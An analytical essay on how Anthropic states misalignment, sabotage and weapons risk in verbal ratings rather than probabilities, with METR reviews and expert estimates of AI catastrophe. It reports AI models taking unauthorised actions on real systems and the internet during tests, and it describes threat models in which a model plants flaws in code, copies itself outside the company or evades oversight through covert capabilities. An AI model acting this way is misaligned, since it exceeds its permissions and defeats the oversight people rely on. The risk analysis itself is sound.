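OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do before any safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also rates how much danger remains after its safeguards, which is closer to what most people want to know. It publishes these ratings in risk reports, using phrases such as "very low". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the reports. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell from these phrases how much more danger that means.

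### The ratings so far

Anthropic's first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the 60-page report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and examined nine routes from a misaligned model to a catastrophe.

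Anthropic then made such reports part of its safety policy and said it expected to publish one every three to six months. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered all the company's models, including those that only its staff use, and rated four risks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, covered a single new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The August edition of the *Risk Report* (2026) again covered all the company's models.

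| Report | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Misaligned actions by deployed models | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by an AI model | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research that dangerously speeds up technology | Very low |
| February 2026 | Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |
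| April 2026 | Misalignment in Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

"Sabotage" and "misalignment in high-stakes settings" are names for nearly the same risk. In both, a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research.

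Anthropic has kept the August rating. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, one of the documents it publishes with each new model, states that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "is low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the same rating and tentatively agrees with it.

### One word for several quantities

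Anthropic gave no numerical ranges for the rating words in its February table or its April overview. It also used "low" in two ways. In the February table, "low" is one step worse than "very low", but below the table Anthropic wrote that risks were "low for each of our priority threat models", including three it had rated "very low" in the table. An outside reader's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), described automated research as staying at "low" in August, which matches the sentence below the February table but not the table itself, where that risk is "very low".

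It is also unclear whose risk the word measures. The table has only one rating for each risk, but Anthropic said in February that it considers both the danger its own systems add to that from other developers and the danger if every developer had similar models and practices. These can be very different. If ten companies sold models that were equally useful to a terrorist, withdrawing one would change almost nothing, so each could truthfully report that it added very little risk, even if the ten together were a serious danger.

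Anthropic concluded from these low ratings that its development and deployment of AI so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test". That conclusion depends on how low the risks are. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a 1-in-1,000 chance of it is an expected loss of $10 billion, and a 1-in-a-million chance is an expected loss of $10 million. Some people would call both chances "very low". The company's benefits to society might outweigh either loss, but readers can't check this without knowing which probability the staff had in mind.

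### Half as much again of an unknown risk

The February report contains one number about the size of the sabotage risk. Sabotage would do most of its harm indirectly, by making a later catastrophe more likely, and Anthropic prioritized cases where the increase would be "very large". A footnote gives the example of "a 50%+ proportional increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe of the sort discussed in the report's next section. According to another footnote, the expected harm from a 50% increase would be about half that of the risks in that section.

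The size of a proportional increase depends on the starting level. A 50% increase takes a 10% chance of catastrophe to 15%, but takes a 0.1% chance to only 0.15%. If there is a 1% chance that a model carries out sabotage serious enough to cause this increase, sabotage adds 1 in 2,000 to the chance of catastrophe in the first case and 1 in 200,000 in the second. Anthropic gave neither the starting level nor the chance of such sabotage.

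The footnotes also seem inconsistent with the ratings. In the report's next section, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". If sabotage would increase that risk by half, and sabotage is unlikely, then its expected harm should be well under half of that risk. But Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage slightly higher, at "very low but not negligible". One possible explanation is that the rating for automated research covers only current models, while sabotage by a current model would raise the danger from future ones. The increase would then be measured from a future risk that Anthropic hadn't rated. Another is that the increase could be much more than 50%. If Anthropic had given numbers, readers could have seen at once which explanation was right.

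### A comparison inside a category

In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It thought the model was the best-aligned it had released, but also far more capable than earlier ones and more often left to work by itself. The comparison is useful because it separates models that would otherwise have the same rating, but it doesn't show how much the risk rose, which could have been by a tenth or tenfold.

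Anthropic had also changed what it was rating. In February it counted harm from "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", but in April it excluded "honest mistakes". It also excluded harm through outside organisations in April, because Mythos Preview was available only to selected customers, so the number of pathways fell from eight to six. The February and April ratings therefore don't describe the same event, though Anthropic could still fairly judge the new model riskier within the narrower definition.

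A model can do harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. Under its April method, Anthropic therefore assessed the chance of an attempt from evidence about the model's behaviour, and the chance of success from evidence about the company's monitoring and security.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questioned how far the first part supported its conclusion. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", arguing that its assessment would probably have detected a consistently misaligned model. The strength of this argument depends on how likely detection was. Suppose there was a 5% chance beforehand that the model was misaligned in this way, and that a well-behaved model always passes. A pass then lowers the chance to about 0.5% if the assessment catches 90% of misaligned models,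 but only to about 2% if it catches 60%. Redwood also granted that models at this level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before considering the assessment. If so, the assessment is a smaller part of the reason to think a catastrophe unlikely than its place in the report suggests.

### The August argument, step by step

In August Anthropic set out its reasoning more formally, defining misalignment risk as the total expected unmitigated catastrophic harm from misalignment in its two strongest models at the time, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. This is an expected loss, which is what Moody's said its letter ratings measured.

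Anthropic then divided the total. One part is harm through eight pathways it had identified, such as a model planting flaws in code to help later models or copying itself to computers outside the company. The rest is harm through pathways nobody had thought of and harm from deliberately engineered misalignment.

For the eight pathways, it separated three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is behaviour that staff have already seen. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model in a wide range of situations without anyone having noticed it, and unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular ones. The expected harm from each kind is

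probability that it exists × harm it would do × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

This is a sound way to break down the problem. But Anthropic filled in the factors with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm it would do | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, staff have seen examples | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No rating | "Somewhat likely" |
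| Unknown, context-dependent | No separate rating | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |

Much of the table depends on the earlier claim that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately get around the company's oversight. Staff had found no sign of severe pervasive misalignment and took this as evidence that there was none. That inference is reasonable only if the models could not have hidden the signs. Anthropic acknowledged this, and the first limitation it lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

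The entry "very unlikely" combines four supporting claims. Anthropic judged unknown severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and, separately, on its tests of the models' behaviour. It judged such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments in which it had deliberately trained models to misbehave and, separately, on a review of the training process.

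Whether these four lines of evidence add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means a third, and each line alone would move someone from even odds to the corresponding figure. The odds against misalignment are then 4 to 1, 2 to 1, 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the lines are independent, the odds multiply to 64 to 1, a chance of misalignment of about 1.5%. If they all depend on the same assumption about covert capabilities, they may amount to only one line of evidence, and the chance could still be 20%. The true chance is probably somewhere between, and Anthropic's phrase doesn't show where in that range its staff put it.

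The judgement that safeguards would "likely" prevent harm has a similar structure. For harm that could still be reversed, Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many of these would happen where the company was monitoring, that staff would probably detect at least one, and that they would then probably stop the harm. If each of the four steps has a 95% chance, all four together have an 81% chance. If each has a 70% chance, the total falls to 24%, and the harm is more likely to occur than to be stopped.

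### Two readings of one product

Two careful readers could turn the words in the table's middle row, on unknown pervasive misalignment, into numbers. Anthropic gave no rating for the harm, so each reader would also have to estimate the chance that such misalignment would lead to a catastrophe if nothing stopped it.

| Factor | Anthropic's wording | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
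| Misalignment exists | "Very unlikely" | 10% | 1% |
| It would cause a catastrophe if unchecked | None | 50% | 5% |
| Safeguards fail to prevent it | Prevention "somewhat likely" | 45% | 20% |
| Chance of a catastrophe | | 2.25%, or 1 in 44 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Both readings are defensible. The climate panel's "very unlikely" includes both 10% and 1%, while the American intelligence scale's includes 10% but not 1%. The 55% and 80% chances of prevention are the two ends of the American scale's "likely" range. Yet the first reader's result is 225 times the second's. If the readers had agreed on the unrated factor, their results would still differ by a factor of more than 22. For a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the expected loss is $225 billion for the first reader and $1 billion for the second.

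The first reader might object that nobody would call a 1-in-44 chance of catastrophe "low". That is fair, and it suggests that Anthropic's staff had smaller numbers in mind. But then the reader is partly using the final word, "low", to interpret the words that went into the calculation, when the calculation was supposed to justify the final word.

The parts also have to be added together, and whether the total is low depends on how low each part is. Anthropic rated the expected harm from known misalignment, context-dependent misalignment and deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". If "low" means anything below 1%, those three could add up to nearly 3% before counting the other parts or any reduction from safeguards.

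### A higher rating for greater uncertainty

Anthropic raised the overall rating after two disclosures. As it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside company misconfigured a test environment. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's own tests. In both cases the testers had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards.

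Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says that the move to "low" reflected "our increased uncertainty". The company did not present these incidents as proof that the danger had grown, and it noted in August that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". When it published the August report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the AISI incident.

Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise an expected loss. Suppose staff had been 95% sure that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 0.1%, but thought there was a 5% chance that they had misunderstood the models and it was really 2%. Their overall estimate would be about 0.2%. If the incidents raised that 5% to 25%, the overall estimate would rise to about 0.6%, almost three times as high, although 0.1% would still be the most likely figure.

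So Anthropic's step may have been right, but one word is now used for both the size of the risk and the company's uncertainty about it. The climate panel and the intelligence agencies try to report these separately. A reader who sees "low" can't tell whether staff thought the models had become more dangerous or whether staff had become less sure that the models were safe. If staff had become less sure, the first step should be to investigate, beginning with the unread transcripts. If those were reassuring, the rating could fall again without any change in the models.

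Anthropic had already used a better format in February, when it described the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". If it had described misalignment risk in August as "very low, but with substantial uncertainty", readers would have learned more, though they still wouldn't have known what "very low" meant.

News reports mostly dropped the distinction. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) correctly linked the new rating to the incidents, but its headline described risks as rising. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in February Anthropic had estimated a "very low" chance of such situations. This confuses an expected harm with a probability, as investors did with Moody's grades and S&P's. The mistake is easy to make because "risk"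 can mean either.

### Two corrections

Two months earlier, Anthropic had corrected a risk rating from "low" to "very low" in the changelog of its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5. That one-step difference attracted much less attention.

A reader would have had trouble noticing the error. "Low" would have looked natural for a newer model after the April rating of "very low, but higher than for previous models", and Anthropic had used the word loosely before. Readers could not have caught the error from the rest of the card, because no particular test result implies "very low" instead of "low". At most, they could have compared the card with other Anthropic documents and asked which one was right. If the card had instead estimated three factors at 1%, 10% and 20% and given their product as 0.2%, any reader could have multiplied them and found that it should be 0.02%.

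The other correction was more serious. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. It counted these filters among its safeguards in February, when it rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic therefore revised the February rating in its August report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade" and notes that the new rating was still no worse than "low".

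Numerical estimates would have made the correction more informative, though they would not have revealed the missing filters, since a February estimate would have relied on the same false assumption. Suppose the filters stop 99% of dangerous requests, and 5% of such requests came through the unfiltered contractor conversations. Then almost 6% of dangerous requests got through, instead of 1%. If only 0.1% came from contractors, about 1.1% got through, and the gap hardly mattered. Readers can see that the verbal rating got worse, but not which of these cases is closer to the truth. The Next Web considered the missing filters the most serious matter in the report, but most coverage led with the change to the misalignment rating.

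### What METR found

Anthropic removes some evidence from the public versions of its reports because it is commercially sensitive or could help people misuse the models. Outsiders therefore depend on reviewers who can see more of the evidence. METR reviewed the 2025 pilot report and agreed with its conclusion.

In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which made much the same argument as the sabotage section of the February report. METR (2026) drew on non-public evidence from Anthropic and on its own work, including measurements of the length of software tasks the model can complete and early results from unreleased tests. It agreed with the overall rating in March, but named several supporting claims it considered weak. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions.

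The review of the section on automated research was less favourable. The report concluded that the risk was very low, but in the updated version of *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR had seen additional non-public material before reaching this verdict, and it again published both an original and an updated review (METR, 2026).

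In its February report, Anthropic spent about 45 pages on sabotage and five on automated research, and gave automated research the more reassuring rating. A short argument can be enough if a danger is obviously remote, and Anthropic believed that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research fully. But someone who saw only the table would have had no reason to trust one rating less than the other, so a confidence rating beside each would have helped.

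METR reviewed the August report in two parts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

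METR had much more access for the second part. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. Anthropic believed those models had not crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, but METR thought it plausible that they already had.

### What agreement on "low" can mean

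A reviewer can confirm much about a rating without a numerical range. METR could check whether Anthropic had described the evidence accurately, whether the argument had gaps, and whether one model was riskier than another. It could also reach its May finding without numbers, because five pages of argument can be too little to support a rating of "very low" under any sensible definition of the term.

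A reviewer's agreement with an ordinal rating can't confirm the probability behind it. Suppose Anthropic rates a risk "low", meaning a yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, and a reviewer uses "low" for anything below 1 in 100. If the reviewer's estimate is 1 in 200, both will report "low" although their estimates differ at least fiftyfold. Sherman Kent's colleagues similarly all approved the phrase "serious possibility" while meaning different odds by it. Two organisations could also dispute whether a risk is "low" or "very low" although both believe it is 1 in 1,000.

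The argument over the early warning threshold went better because the threshold is numerical. Anthropic set it at twice the pace of AI progress before AI was helping. In September it wrote in the Opus 5.5 system card that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate, published a few days before the November commentary, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. Mowshowitz therefore objected strongly to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

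The speed-up is difficult to measure, and estimates fall both above and below 2, so neither Anthropic nor METR is obviously wrong. But they know what they disagree about, and better measurements could settle it. Because the threshold is about capability rather than risk, METR could doubt Anthropic's conclusion about the threshold while agreeing that the risk was low.

### Should Anthropic use words?

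There is a reasonable case for giving a rating instead of a probability. The climate panel's rules would probably rule out a likelihood on such thin evidence, and journalists would repeat a figure such as 0.3% without the 186 pages of argument behind it. The staff who wrote it would also be under pressure to make the next figure smaller. On this view, the rating is only a label, and the reports are valuable for the evidence that Anthropic discloses. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of the reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic revealed so much that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

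Much of this defence is right, and a single precise number would probably do more harm than good. But the defence works for ratings that describe the state of the evidence, and Anthropic's ratings describe an amount of harm. The company multiplies and adds its factors, then compares the result with the benefits of its work. As with Moody's CDO ratings, nobody can judge a product of three factors to be low without some idea of how large the factors are. If the staff have such an idea, readers can't recover it from the verbal ratings. Otherwise, the formula makes the conclusion look more rigorous than it is, which is the usual objection to using numbers.

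Other people who work on these questions have used probabilities instead. The foundation Open Philanthropy asked reviewers of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on AI catastrophe to give rough subjective probabilities, even for loosely defined claims. *Alignment report reviewer questions* explains that Open Philanthropy preferred these to words like "plausible" and "unlikely". Some Anthropic staff have also publicly given personal probabilities for much more vaguely defined catastrophes.

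Mowshowitz more bluntly calls the ratings "ultimately" a "function of vibes". In this account, Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up a little with each model, and the company decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the decisions are usually good, but wants to know in advance which results would change them, especially for biological weapons. This is a smaller request than a probability of catastrophe, and Anthropic could meet it now, since its April update already had a section on observations that could change its assessment.

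For the overall rating, Anthropic could adapt the practice of the Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts put numbers in their internal drafts and removed them before publication. Each author and each METR reviewer would write down a range for every factor before seeing anyone else's. If the ranges were close, Anthropic could publish a wide range beside "low", such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 over the next year, along with its reasons. If they were far apart, it could instead report that people had different levels of risk in mind when they agreed on "low".

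## Expert probabilities of an AI catastrophe

Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low" describe models it has already built. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). GDN Online reported that he also called the risk from existing models "low". The two statements are compatible because the probability covers models built over the next ten years.

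People in the field call the probability someone assigns to an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". The term doesn't specify what counts as doom or by when, so two people who both answer "10%" may be estimating the probabilities of different events.

### The tournament and its sequel

The most careful attempt to collect these probabilities was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in particular risks and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. They answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and could earn money by persuading one another. The tournament defined extinction as a human population below 5,000, and Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger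 on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the results for all causes combined. The median specialist put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. These are their estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100:

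| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, so the institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants were 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the specialists. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31.

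At the start of the study, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%, 250 times as high. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy.

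### One word, many questions

Public statements usually define the event less carefully. In September 2025, an interviewer asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, for a p(doom). Amodei dislikes the term but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). These figures add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for outcomes in between, so at least one of the phrases must cover more than it seems to. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* restated the bad outcome as a "society-ending disaster", which is more specific than anything in Amodei's answer.

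In a 2023 podcast interview, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave two probabilities, which differed because they were for different events (Fortune, 2023). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction.

| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
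|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years | By 2100 | 25%, later 20% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | The same | By 2100 | 0.10%, later 0.12% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover with many or most humans dead | None stated | 10–20% |
| Christiano, 2023 | "Doom" | Shortly after AI reaches human level | Up to about 50% |
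| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |

One person could hold both Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10%, because Amodei's is the chance that things go badly and Hubinger's is the chance that all humans die, which is only one way for things to go badly. The period an estimate covers matters as much as the event. If the concerned group's 25% were spread evenly between 2023 and 2100, it would come to about 3.7% per decade, so Hubinger's lower number would imply almost three times as much risk in the next ten years. If Hubinger's 10% per decade continued until 2100, the total would be about 54%.

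Some estimates also assume a particular response from governments and companies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, their median estimate was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded. (People who attend such an event aren't a sample of experts or of the public.) Someone who agrees with that 70%, but thinks there is a 50% chance of regulation that would reduce it to 10%, has an overall probability of 40%. A government deciding whether to regulate needs the 70% and the 10%, and can't recover them from the 40%. In the 2023 study, six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

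### The case against using these numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on any of these estimates. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, but argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past frequencies, a causal model or a record of good judgement, and none of these can justify an estimate for AI extinction.

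Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor say that choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution or accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

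Defenders of forecasting answer that people make useful forecasts of other events with no obvious precedent. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the combined forecast on the website Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion. This forecast was a success, but the forecasters had fresh news every day and learned the outcome within weeks. The 2023 study suggests that the choice of precedent matters much more for AI. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, while the sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. No data can show which comparison is better, so Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that past frequencies can't provide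 a probability of AI catastrophe.

A causal model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers know how often smaller asteroids hit and how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests also help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy harvests. There is no comparable model of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this doesn't address control.

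An incomplete model can still be useful, because it makes forecasters state what would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and identifies an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if not, it will rise to 29.7%:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

An outsider can later check whether the participant's estimate moved as promised. The same arithmetic can reveal inconsistencies. Someone who gives catastrophe a 1 in 1,000,000 chance and a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance can't consistently say that the attack would raise the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 1,000. The chance of a catastrophe following such an attack would then be 1 in 100,000, ten times the stated total. These checks make a forecaster's reasoning easier to criticise, but the inputs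 are still judgements, so the checks don't provide what the asteroid model does.

### Can a track record vouch for a forecaster?

The remaining reason to trust these probabilities is the forecaster's record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasting skill may not carry over from one subject to another. If an excellent election forecaster announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it.

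Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that ordinary scores barely penalize people who overestimate rare events. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score, and they conclude that such a bias is "simply empirically undetectable".

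The trillion depends heavily on their assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions, so that one may simply get easier ones. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%. On those questions the second forecaster's score is worse by about 0.000033 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.00058. The number of such questions needed is therefore about

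(1.645 × 0.00058 ÷ 0.000033)² ≈ 800.

That means about 80,000 questions in all, or 800 if the organisers choose only rare events. This is a lot of work but feasible, so a tournament could identify people who routinely give a 1% probability to events that almost never happen. It still couldn't show that someone who is accurate about rare floods and coups is accurate about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to study it and because a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. The tournament's sample somewhat supports this, since about 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

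They also offer a weaker explanation, that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has an incentive to report the high end because the logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, imposes an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that happens. But the incentive is actually to report the average, as they acknowledge in a footnote. For someone who thinks 0.01% and 10% are equally likely to be right, the average is about 5%. That is the correct figure for calculating an expected loss, even though it may look too high.

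People who refuse to use probabilities still have to judge the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and asked whether policies should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This political principle is defensible, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

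### What the first scored questions show

By 2025, researchers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

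Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100, so these results don't show that the specialists are closer to the truth about extinction. Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

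The results weaken one reason for low estimates, the belief that powerful AI is far away. Someone who relied on that belief and was surprised by the Olympiad result should raise their estimate. However, sceptics and concerned participants in the 2023 study already agreed that powerful AI would probably exist by 2100. They disagreed about whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone and how well society would respond, and a mathematics contest is poor evidence about any of these.

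### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability is the wrong format for the risk of an AI catastrophe. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes adding two measures from the theory of evidence. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and "plausibility" is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

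Lohn explains belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. An observer has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the others. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. At most four do, because two are blank, so the plausibility is 4/6. An observer who assumed that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the three unseen sides, and would disappear if the observer looked at them.

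For AI risk, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (*C*), certainty that there won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, plausibility is *C* + *I*, and Lohn calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*). Two very different experts can then both report 25%:

| | *C* | *N* | *I* | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
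| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mostly ignorant expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Lohn applies this to the factor of 250 in the 2023 study (calling the event "extinction", although the study also counted a permanent collapse). The sceptics might have meant 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.1%. The concerned group might have meant 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998, which gives 25%. The two groups would then see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn doesn't claim that they thought this. Their arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe, but nobody asked them the extra questions that would settle the matter.

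A common objection to these measures is that they don't determine which action to take. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would prevent a $100 million loss. The well-informed expert's expected loss is $25 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. The mostly ignorant expert's expected loss is $100,000 if the buyer uses belief and $99.7 million with plausibility. Converting the measures back to a probability doesn't give a single expected loss either, because the result depends on the method. Lohn's formula ignores *I* and gives 25%, but dividing *I* equally between the two outcomes gives almost 50%.

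A supporter can reply that the decision depends on how the buyer treats ignorance, and that "25%" doesn't show this. That is a good reason to report both measures, but not to act on plausibility alone, because plausibility is high for anything nobody has evidence against. For example, an alien landing that nobody can rule out could score almost 1. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and add questions about the strength of the evidence for and against.

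Combining experts who disagree is harder. In another of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. Analysts have to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean and which of two standard formulas to use. Dempster's rule discards the part where the experts contradict each other and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance.

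| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |

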